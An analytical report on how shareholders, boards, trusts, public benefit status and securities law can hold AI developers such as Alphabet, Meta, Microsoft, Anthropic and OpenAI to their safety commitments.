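The 2025 vote against Manifold's predecessor, Helge Lund, is also weak evidence that protest votes remove people, because Lund had already announced his departure when 24.28% of votes went against him. BP says it then asked investors for their reasons and used the answers in choosing a new chair. Britain's governance code calls for that kind of response when at least 20% of votes go against the board. The vote against Manifold fell just short of that level. The United States has no such code.

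At the same meeting, BP's shareholders used a more effective power by refusing to let the board revoke binding resolutions that required the company to report on climate change. They had passed these resolutions in 2015 and 2019. The board needed 75% of the vote to revoke them, but 52.53% voted against. An AI developer, by contrast, can rewrite its safety framework without asking its shareholders.

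At Alphabet and Meta, protest votes have no chance of unseating anyone, though they can be large once the founders' votes are removed:

| Director, 2026 | Support as counted | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|
| John Hennessy, Alphabet | 85.0% | 53.8% |
| Frances Arnold, Alphabet | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| John Elkann, Meta | 82.7% | 44.6% |
| Peggy Alford, Meta | 86.4% | 56.3% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 93.6% | 79.4% |

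The estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* and corpgov. Hennessy's estimate rises to about 62% if Page and Brin's were the only high-vote shares voted. He would still have won with about 68% of the total vote if every outside vote had gone against him.

These results are hard to interpret as a message about AI safety. Hennessy and Alford chair the committees responsible for governance, so investors who dislike the founders' extra votes have an obvious reason to oppose them. Elkann had missed roughly a quarter or more of his meetings, but so had another Meta director, Dana White, who got 72.5% of the outside vote. Proxy cards have no space for reasons, so a campaign over a broken safety commitment would have to publicise its complaint well before the meeting and persuade large investors to repeat it when they explained their votes.

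Such campaigns may become more common in the United States if companies exclude more shareholder proposals, because a company that leaves out a proposal about its safety framework must still let shareholders vote on its directors. Taylor and colleagues already see investors turning to director elections when they cannot get a proposal onto the ballot.

### What large funds can threaten

A large fund would have the most influence over a company if it could tell the board what it wanted and warn that it would vote against a director if the board refused, but in February 2025 the SEC's staff made that warning risky.

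An investor that holds more than 5% of a company's voting shares must disclose its stake. The full form, Schedule 13D, requires details of the investor's plans for the company. Investors that do not aim to influence control can file a much shorter form, Schedule 13G, which index managers rely on at thousands of companies. Under the new guidance, an investor may lose the right to use the short form if it presses managers for a specific change and says or implies that it will oppose directors unless the change is made. It would then have to file the long form within five business days, and could not vote its shares or buy more during a cooling-off period. This would be a serious problem for an index fund, which has to keep buying shares as savers' money comes in.

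BlackRock and Vanguard suspended their meetings with companies. BlackRock resumed them on 24 February and Vanguard in early March, according to *Both Vanguard and BlackRock Resume Engagements Following Corp Fin Guidance* (2025). State Street added a preface to its voting policy, as the law firm Fenwick notes. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) warned that the guidance could even cast doubt on published policies that say when a manager will vote against directors.

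A fund can still vote against any director and discuss its views with the company. It could tell Microsoft that it wants an annual statement of compliance with the company's safety framework, then vote against the chair in December if none appeared. But it could not safely tell Microsoft in June that its vote for the chair depended on the statement. Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G* (2025) predicted that companies would face less pressure from large investors and get less informative feedback from them.

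The argument for the restriction is that an investor who owns 7% of a company and dictates its policy in private is using real power, and other shareholders may want to know the investor's plans. But voting against directors is a shareholder's most basic right, and a board can respond better to a vote if it knows in advance what would change that vote.

The October 2026 report on Climate Action 100+ extended the SEC's reasoning to coalitions. If investors coordinate their votes through an organisation that recommends how to vote and presses members who disagree, the SEC may treat them as one group and add their stakes together. A disclaimer would not necessarily protect them. *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the SEC brought no charges against BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street. The SEC's report is not a binding rule, but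 the SEC says its analysis covers any similar organisation, which would include one formed to press AI developers on safety.

Investors who hold less than the 5% threshold remain free to threaten to vote against directors. At a company worth $4 trillion, 5% is $200 billion, far more than a coalition of religious orders and mid-sized pension funds would hold. The coalition could openly demand that the board follow the company's safety framework and promise to oppose the chair if the board refused, but it would need the index managers' votes to defeat the chair.

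## What can a board do to keep safety promises?

Directors can demand a model's test results, question the staff who ran the tests and order a delay, while shareholders can only ask for these things. At the large listed developers, though, managers decide when to release a model, and boards mostly give their committees general duties to oversee risk. Evidence from other industries suggests that a safety committee works best when someone who knows about the problems reports to it directly.

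### From a test result to the boardroom

If Google DeepMind's testers find that a new model has reached the company's critical capability level for cyberattacks, the company can still release it once an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. The charters that set out the duties of Alphabet's audit and risk committees do not require any director to see the test results first.

Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, is the executive best placed to inform the board. According to the company's proxy statement, he oversees the teams that handle responsible AI development, along with legal, compliance and government affairs. He might therefore have to tell directors about a danger while preparing to defend the company over it.

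He would probably go to Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee. Its charter, *Risk and Compliance Committee*, lets managers who handle risk contact the committee's directors at any time but doesn't require them to. Once the directors hear of a problem, they can investigate with full access to the company's records and staff, and hire their own experts at the company's expense. But the charter gives them no power to stop a release. They would have to persuade the managers or take the matter to the full board, which met eight times in 2025.

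A board could close this gap with a standing rule that no model above a danger threshold goes on sale until a committee has seen the test results and had, say, a week to object. Directors can impose such a rule on managers at any time, though shareholders would struggle to do so. OpenAI's safety committee already has the power to delay a release.

### What the committee charters cover

Microsoft and Meta assign AI to a board committee by name. Alphabet and Amazon rely on broader wording.

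| Company | Committee | Wording that covers AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy | "responsible artificial intelligence" |
| Meta | Privacy and Product Compliance | "artificial intelligence development and implementation, and related risk exposures" |
| Alphabet | Risk and Compliance | no mention of AI; "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks" |
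| Amazon | Audit | no mention of AI; "risk management policies, including business continuity and operational risks" |

Microsoft quotes the committee's charter in *Reporting governance and approach*. The committee also handles environmental sustainability, privacy, antitrust, trade and national security, so it must divide its time between AI and many other subjects. Meta's wording comes from its 2025 proxy statement, as quoted by Wenger (2026) in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, a review for Glass Lewis. Amazon (2026) adds in its proxy statement that its nominating committee oversees "corporate social responsibility and related risks". None of this wording refers to a frontier safety framework.

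A committee can still take up a subject that its charter does not name. California can now fine a developer for violating its own framework, so Alphabet's risk committee, which oversees legal compliance, could take up a breach. It is less clear whether Amazon's audit committee could. Amazon's *Audit Committee Charter* lists legal compliance among the committee's general purposes, but the specific duty concerns legal matters that could materially affect the accounts, and a $1 million fine would be too small to do so.

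Naming a subject does not ensure that a committee deals with it well, either. Meta's wording also covers "youth and well-being", and in August 2026 the company agreed to pay about $18 billion over that subject. But the states had sued in 2023, so much of the harm they alleged predated the proxy statement with that wording.

### Alphabet's new risk committee

Alphabet's board made its audit committee responsible for civil and human rights in 2020. Three years later, investors asked for a separate risk committee. Their proposal, *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (Investor Alliance for Human Rights, 2023), argued that the company's record on privacy, content and AI raised doubts about the audit committee's ability to oversee them.

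Alphabet eventually created a risk committee to settle a lawsuit, which shareholders had brought on the company's behalf over its antitrust troubles. Alphabet promised to spend $500 million on compliance and to move overall risk oversight out of the audit committee, according to Kohler in *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight. Should You as Well?*

On 22 October 2025 the board adopted the new committee's charter and revised the *Audit Committee Charter*. Neither document mentions AI or keeps the reference to civil and human rights. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that works with pension funds and other investors, objected that no committee was now clearly responsible for human rights, including AI's effects on them.

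The risk committee met once in 2025, while the audit committee met thirteen times. But the risk committee had existed for only ten weeks, and its charter requires at least four meetings a year, so its 2026 total will be a fairer test. A more lasting concern is that the same three directors make up both committees. One of them, Robin Washington, also chairs the pay committee and is president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce.

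SHARE and other investors asked Alphabet to add oversight of AI, including its risks to human rights, to the audit committee's charter. The board replied that all ten directors oversee AI together, that broad charters let committees adapt, and that the risk committee deals with AI "as needed". But the risk committee's charter excludes any risk that the full board oversees directly, so, read literally, it gives the committee no responsibility for AI.

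The proposal got 3.7% of the vote in June 2026, or an estimated 11.5% of the outside vote. An earlier version, which cited Google's AI launches of 2023, got 7.4%, according to PRI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* can't be right to suggest that the 2026 proposal prompted the company to create the risk committee before the vote, because the proposal includes a complaint about the October changes and so must have been written after them.

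Investors had a reasonable ground for voting no, because the proposal would have made the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI just after Alphabet had moved most non-financial risks out of that committee. Yet in a Glass Lewis survey that Wenger cites, 49% of US investors wanted a committee charter or similar document to assign AI oversight. The survey presumably counted each investor once, while the vote counted shares, so a few very large managers could account for much of the gap between the two results. The low vote also lets Alphabet leave similar proposals off its next three ballots, if Rule 14a-8 remains in force.

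### Expertise and independence

Directors will struggle to question a safety test they don't understand. By 2026, 37% of S&P 500 companies said they had a director with experience of AI, up from 11% four years earlier, according to EY's *Proxy season review 2026* (2026). Only 5% of all directors had such experience, so boards with any such directors typically have one or two. In a wider sample of 3,048 US companies, ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 16% disclosed a director with AI skills and 8% disclosed board oversight of AI.

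Oversight is more common at the largest companies. Wenger found that 54% of the S&P 100 described board-level oversight of AI in their 2025 proxy statements. Of all the companies, about a third had assigned it to a specific committee, 45% had an AI policy, and 28% had both a policy and board oversight. The connection between the two is fairly weak, since about half of the companies with board oversight had a policy, compared with 37% of the rest. In Europe, about seven in ten large companies had board oversight of AI by 2026, according to *Board Oversight of Cybersecurity & AI* (2026).

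All these counts measure what companies disclose. A company may credit a director with AI experience for having run a business that sold AI software, but that work is poor preparation for judging whether a model could help someone make a virus.

Expertise on a board can also go with more risk-taking. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and thought them worth taking for shareholders.

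Alphabet's board has plenty of scientific knowledge, but its risk committee has little. John Hennessy is an eminent computer scientist, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel-winning chemical engineer, could question a claim about chemical weapons. Both serve on the governance committee. The three members of the risk committee made their careers mainly in finance. Alphabet could fix this quickly, since all directors may attend committee meetings and the risk committee can hire its own experts.

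Independent directors are also a weaker check than they appear. Stock-exchange rules treat directors as independent if they have no close ties to the company's management, such as a recent job there. Seven of Alphabet's ten directors qualify, including John Doerr, who joined the board in 1999 and has about 22 million high-vote shares through a trust. Page and Brin have enough votes to replace any of the seven. At Amazon, a shareholder proposal in PRI's database called for an independent chair, partly because the chair, Jeff Bezos, had become co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI company that could compete or do business with Amazon.

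Even directors willing to act need support inside the company. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. A board that stopped a profitable release could face similar resistance if it had not explained its reasons to the staff.

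### Safety committees at banks and Boeing

Banks provide useful evidence on board risk committees because the 2008 crisis tested many of these committees at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored more than 70 large US banks on the strength of their risk management. The score combined the rank and pay of the chief risk officer with features of the board's risk committee, such as how often it met and whether an independent member had financial experience. During the crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns.

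That study cannot separate the effect of the committee from that of a powerful risk officer. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis when the risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. More common measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no clear link to banks' results or went with worse ones.

Neither study proves cause and effect, since a cautious bank may both promote its risk officer and lend more carefully. But they suggest that an AI developer should consider reporting lines as well as committees. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for building the models. This resembles the arrangement that was associated with worse results at banks.

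US law has since required large banks to have a board risk committee. Silicon Valley Bank had one when it collapsed in March 2023, but the bank had gone without a chief risk officer for most of the previous year.

Boeing's board had no committee devoted to safety when two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Later in 2019 the board created an Aerospace Safety Committee, and the company set up a safety department that reported to the committee. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The US aviation regulator then audited production of the 737 MAX, and Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks. A group of experts found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety.

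Boeing still had serious faults on its factory floor more than four years after creating its board safety committee, though nobody knows what its record would have been without the committee. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require the boards of AI startups to have an AI safety committee. Such a law would stop a company from abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient, but the directors would still depend on what staff told them.

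### Internal auditors who report to directors

An internal audit team checks whether the rest of the company follows its own rules. Its members are employees, but they can take their findings to the board. The chair of Alphabet's audit committee meets the head of internal audit at least once a quarter. Amazon's audit committee reviews all significant internal audit reports and sometimes meets the head of internal audit separately from other managers.

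The direct line to directors matters most when senior managers are the problem. In 2002, internal auditors at the telecoms company WorldCom found that it had hidden billions of dollars of costs. The finance chief asked the head of the team, Cynthia Cooper, to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the audit committee instead, and the board dismissed the finance chief that month.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, apply the same reasoning to AI companies. Directors often work part-time and rely on managers for information, so they need an independent ally inside the company, such as internal audit.

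A board could tell its internal auditors to list every commitment in the company's safety framework, check each one against the company's records and report any breach to the directors. This would need no new law or shareholder vote. The auditors could easily check whether a test took place, whether it came before the release and who signed it off. They would probably need outside specialists to judge whether the test was any good, since most of them trained in accounting or computer systems.

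### Outside ethics boards

Some companies have also appointed outside experts to advise on the harm their products could do. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Thousands of employees and others protested against the inclusion of one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google shut the council down little more than a week after announcing it.

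Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police cameras, had an ethics board for three years. In June 2022, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced plans to put Taser-equipped drones in schools. It had not consulted the board first, and nine of the eleven members resigned, according to Schuett and colleagues. Axon paused the project. The board's advice was not binding, but the members put pressure on the company by resigning publicly. They could do this only once, and Axon replaced the board with a council that comments on a limited number of products.

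A company can agree to be bound by outsiders' decisions, as Meta is by its Oversight Board's rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could review model releases, commission outside tests and perhaps veto or delay a release. They also warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they expected the ethics board to catch mistakes. A power to delay seems easier for a company to accept than a veto, and even a short delay would give directors time to step in.

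In 2026, investors proposed an AI advisory council at Amazon. Their resolution emphasised systems that Amazon uses to hire, schedule, discipline and dismiss people (United for Respect, 2026). Warehouse and other frontline workers would have held most of the seats. They would have known a lot about those systems, but not about whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

### Pay tied to safety

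Boards can also give executives a financial reason to keep a promise. After Chinese and Russian hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft announced in 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses.

The amount tied to security is small for Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*, a German report on Microsoft's pay disclosures, explains that 70% of his annual cash bonus depends on financial results and 30% on the board's rating of his operational performance. If security makes up a third of that rating, it determines 10% of the bonus. In the year to June 2025, Nadella's bonus was $9.5 million, which implies a target of about $7.5 million. The board rated his operational performance at 152% of target, so on that assumption the security portion was worth roughly $1.1 million.

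His total pay that year was $96.5 million, including $84.2 million in shares. If he had scored zero on security, he would have lost little more than 1% of his pay. A rise of less than 1.5% in the value of his shares would have offset that loss.

The board can impose a larger penalty at its own discretion. For the year to June 2024, Nadella asked it to reduce his bonus because of the security failures, and it cut the bonus by about half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63%. In the year to June 2026, his pay fell by about $6 million, to $90.6 million. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributes the fall to lower revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business.

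Boeing went much further after the 2024 accident, basing 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft division on safety and quality. Financial results had previously counted for 75% of the score.

A bonus formula that gives safety a heavy weight can still reward the wrong thing. In 2010 an explosion on Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, killed eleven people and caused a huge oil spill. Safety made up a quarter of the formula for Transocean executives' bonuses, but the formula gave a lot of weight to the rate of ordinary accidents, which had been low. The company called 2010 its best year for safety and paid executives about two-thirds of the maximum safety bonus. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it rewarded managers for reducing everyday complaints about a chatbot and ignored the small chance of a catastrophe.

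At Meta, a 2026 shareholder proposal for a report on tying executives' pay to child safety got 3.4% of the vote. Among shareholders other than Zuckerberg, support was about 11%, compared with 54% to 59% for earlier child-safety proposals. Support may have been lower because investors prefer to leave pay formulas to the board. Tying pay to child safety would also do little to influence Zuckerberg, because he takes a $1 salary and no bonus, and his fortune depends on Meta's share price.

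To guard against rare disasters, a board could hold back part of executives' shares for several years and cancel them if it later found that the company had broken a safety commitment or hidden a test result. Banks in Britain already have to defer part of their senior managers' bonuses in a similar way. US stock-exchange rules require listed companies to recover some executive pay that was based on incorrect accounts. Those rules don't cover pay earned while breaking a safety promise, but a board could add that condition itself.

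## Do trusts and public benefit status protect safety promises?

Anthropic and OpenAI each let a separate body choose some or all of its directors. Both are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. These arrangements protect managers who want to delay a model from investors who want to sell it, but do less to stop managers from releasing a model too early. OpenAI does, however, have a safety committee that can halt a release.

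### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic thought public benefit status was too weak by itself. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the status lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to the public for how they do it. In 2023 the company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and gave them a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this addition Anthropic's main innovation.

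When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it added a special share for its seven founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public, describes five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
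| F | Founder LLC, a company the founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the "Class T directors", a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of directors outside Class T. According to Financial Express, each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide an election. Founders at Alphabet and Meta would lose votes if they sold their high-vote shares, but Anthropic's founders together keep 50.1% of the general votes however many shares the company issues. If one founder leaves, the others still control the full 50.1%.

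*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the arrangement to that of the New York Times Company, where a family trust controls the shares that elect most of the board. The Times trustees act for a family that owns part of the business, whereas Anthropic's trustees gain nothing if the company's shares rise.

Anthropic's Class N shares carry no vote on ordinary matters. According to the newsletter thezvi, their holders include two large investors, Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund to which Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock. Amazon therefore generally cannot vote for safety at Anthropic, even if its own shareholders ask it to.

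Public investors cannot win a general vote against the founders, and the published result will understate how many of them support a proposal. If holders of 70% of the Class A shares vote, Founder LLC casts about 59% of all votes. If it opposed a safety proposal that 60% of the Class A votes supported, the proposal would get 24.6% of all votes. Under the current Rule 14a-8, that would be slightly too low to bring the proposal back after a third vote.

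### Who chooses the seventh director?

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Reuters reported from a September draft of the prospectus that the trust would elect four directors, and that the founders and public shareholders would elect the other three: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and one other person.

Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten CTV News story, reports that the trust has only three board seats of its own. The trust also nominates a seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent before that person can join or leave the board.

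The two accounts are compatible. On the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic classes a majority of the board seats as Class T but writes that the trust "generally" has authority to fill them. thezvi, who read the document closely, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. The best reading is that the trust freely chooses three directors and needs the committee's agreement on the fourth.

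Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board candidates, but it exempts companies where one holder controls the election of most directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has the formal power to elect a majority. It used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. This gives a founder a say in filling the seat that determines whether the trust has a working majority.

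### Who can overrule the trust?

The founders can overrule the trust if enough employees vote with them, according to thezvi. Employees vote through Class E, and each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Those with the most votes have therefore given up much of their personal gain from a higher share price. But they still work for the founders and may want their chosen charities to receive as much as possible.

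Before the listing, investors appear to have had more say in any such decision. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes two routes from the old charter. One required 85% of the general voting power. The other required support from the founders, half of the earliest class of preferred shares and 75% of the votes of the other preferred shares.

The founders' power ends if Founder LLC has too few members. A founder can lose membership by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for serious misconduct. If fewer than three members remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. Reuters reported that successors also count as members, so the arrangement could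 outlast the founders.

Public shareholders would then decide general votes, but the trust would still elect most of the board. Directors would also begin serving three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, such as serious misconduct. An investor who objected to a release might have to wait up to three years to vote against a particular director.

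Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its share. If the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL. But they would no longer answer to trustees whose job was to care about that mission.

### A release that should wait

Suppose Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and tests show that its new model could cause a catastrophe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits it to delay in that situation, but suppose Dario Amodei wants to go ahead.

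He could first ask the board to change the policy. The board must consult the trust before approving a change, but the trustees could not veto it.

If he did not change the policy, the matter might go to the board's safety and risk committee. Its members in October 2026 were Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic says Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, which is useful experience for deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. The two directors could question the staff who ran the tests and take their concerns to the full board. They could stop the release themselves only if the board had given them that power.

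The full board can order a delay if four of its seven members agree. The Amodeis would presumably vote against it, and the third director elected by the founders might join them. In that case, if the trust's three directors all voted for a delay, the seventh director would decide. If that seat were empty, the vote would tie and the motion would fail. The release would then go ahead, because the policy leaves the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer unless the board intervenes.

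The trustees have no vote on the release. They could replace any of their three directors who refused to act, but they could not remove the seventh director without the nominating committee's consent. Only the board can dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, which would give wavering directors better evidence, but Anthropic does not have to hold the model back until the reviewer finishes.

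The other founders may be the most powerful check on Amodei. Any four of them could use the Class F share to elect someone else in his place, though he would probably listen to them long before that. If they agreed with him, they could keep their three directors and ask employees to help overrule the trust. Employees could refuse, or threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to support their chief executive.

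Public shareholders would probably learn of the dispute after the release, if at all. They could sue, sell their shares, complain publicly or vote against the three directors at the next annual meeting, where the founders would outvote them.

### What public benefit law requires

Anthropic's stated public benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law tells the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance three things:

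- the shareholders' financial interests
- the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in the charter

The law does not say how much weight each deserves. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed decision, free of conflicts of interest, that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. In the example, directors who had read the test results could decide that a release would do more good than harm, perhaps because the model would speed up medical research. Even a judge who disagreed would find it hard to conclude that no sensible person would approve the decision.

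Directors who delayed the model would have the same protection. Ordinary Delaware companies already have wide freedom to give up short-term profit, so public benefit status adds little there. The status matters more when someone offers to buy the company. Once the board of an ordinary company decides to sell control for cash, it must generally seek the best price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference to CTV, as Head Topics reports. Twitter's directors faced a high offer and had a duty to their shareholders. Had Twitter been a public benefit corporation, they might also have had to consider the effects on other people.

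People harmed by an AI model cannot sue directors for striking the wrong balance, because the directors owe them no duty under these provisions. Only shareholders can sue, and section 367 requires them to own together at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

Listing therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. At its offer valuation of $1.1 trillion, a 2% stake would be worth $22 billion. A $2 million stake is only about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83, which a small pension fund could afford. A suit brought on the company's behalf would still have to meet the usual requirements for such cases.

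Even a successful suit might do little about a model already on sale. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and most large companies do. Bad faith would remove that protection, but failing to balance the three interests does not count as bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A court could order the directors to reconsider, but by then someone might have copied the model or misused it.

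Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted their stated benefit. The board chooses the standards for measuring progress, and the law does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it. Anthropic could tell investors in this report whether it had kept each promise in its safety policy, but it could also write mainly about useful things people do with its models.

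Few listed companies have public benefit status, and most that do, such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic. Delaware's courts have had few chances to decide what the balancing duty means in practice. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told CTV that the real test will come when serving the public becomes expensive.

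### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and later raised money through a company that the charity controlled. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities' assets, so OpenAI needed them not to object when it reorganised that company as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Both used this position to obtain promises from OpenAI about safety and control.

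The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. If OpenAI lists on those terms, its public shareholders will not elect any directors, whereas Anthropic's shareholders can vote for three.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out her conditions in a statement that October. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. This is much stricter than Delaware's ordinary balancing duty, under which directors must always give some weight to shareholders' financial interests.

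The foundation also kept control of the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. The chair can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information directors regularly get.

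In the earlier example, OpenAI's committee could stop the release without persuading the chief executive, the company's board or its investors, while Anthropic's trustees would depend on the votes of directors they had appointed. A committee that can order another month of testing has an easier decision than trustees or directors who must replace people before they can delay a model. Those trustees or directors will probably hesitate, because replacing people could start a fight over who runs the company.

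OpenAI's arrangement has weaknesses too. Almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves. Jennings gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation's stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, also gives it a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial reason to want Anthropic to grow.

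Public officials also have a role at OpenAI that they lack at Anthropic. Jennings is entitled to advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance, and both attorneys general can go to court to protect the charity. Anthropic started as a company, so the attorneys general have no charitable assets to protect there. A private investor in OpenAI would need to own 2% of the company, worth about $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation, to sue over the balancing duty. An attorney general needs no shares, but may have other priorities or be reluctant to challenge a large local employer.

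### Is it safer to shut investors out?

The case for insulating Anthropic's board is that public shareholders, if they could replace it, might well choose directors less willing to delay a model. The activist campaigns of 2026 mostly pressed companies to adopt AI faster, and few large fund managers support proposals on social issues. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its structure could make it harder to take over the company or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Anyone who trusts the founders on safety should see that as an advantage.

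Anthropic can cite decisions that cost it sales. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and it chose not to build image and video generators to keep computing power for research and safety. The first decision is better evidence of restraint, because a company might also skip image generation to concentrate on more profitable products.

The case against insulation is that the founders may be wrong, and few people could stop them. The founders hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options and unvested awards, worth roughly $141 billion at the offer price. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which would still leave them about $4 billion each on average. Even after giving that money away, they could have other reasons to release a model, such as wanting to beat OpenAI or believing that the world is safer with Anthropic in the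 lead. Kreps warned that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" may sincerely believe that their work benefits humanity and not ask the right questions about how to measure that.

The trust is supposed to provide an outside view. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' experience running institutions could help them notice when managers are avoiding a question, but they would need specialist advice to judge a test for dangerous capabilities.

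The trust's record is short. Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back regardless of competitors in February 2026, more than two years after it created the trust. The trust did not prevent this major retreat, but the trustees may have agreed with it, and their appointees did not become a majority of the board until April, when Narasimhan joined. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" when asked whether the trust really elects a majority.

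Judging by how investors vote, Anthropic has probably lost little support for safety by limiting their power, and it has avoided some pressure to move faster. But it has not given the trustees enough power to replace the check that investors would provide at another company. It could do so, without giving public shareholders more votes, by requiring the trustees' consent before it weakens a core safety commitment or releases a model that should be held back under its policy.

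## When does the law punish a false or broken safety statement?

A company can break US securities law by lying to investors about safety, but usually not by making a sincere safety promise and later breaking it. California and New York go further and can fine a developer for not following its own safety framework, though the developer can rewrite the framework first. The European Union also imposes some safety duties that a company cannot rewrite.

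### What an investor has to prove

Most securities fraud suits by US shareholders rely on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. An investor who sues under it has to prove six things:

1. The company or an executive said something false or misleading on a material point.
2. The speaker knew that or was reckless about it.
3. The statement was connected with the buying or selling of shares.
4. The investor relied on it.
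5. The investor lost money.
6. The falsehood caused the loss.

Courts judge whether a possible event is material by considering both how likely it is and how large it would be, so even a small chance of a catastrophe can be material. A statement can count even if it appears in a safety framework on the company's website rather than in a financial filing. Investors need not have read it, because courts presume that the price of a heavily traded share reflects the company's public statements.

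Intent is the hardest part for investors to prove, because they must describe specific facts that strongly suggest it before they can demand internal documents. The company holds most of the facts about a safety test, so a suit would probably need a leak, a whistleblower or a regulator's report. The SEC has an easier task, since it can demand documents, does not have to prove reliance or loss, and can bring some charges for carelessness alone.

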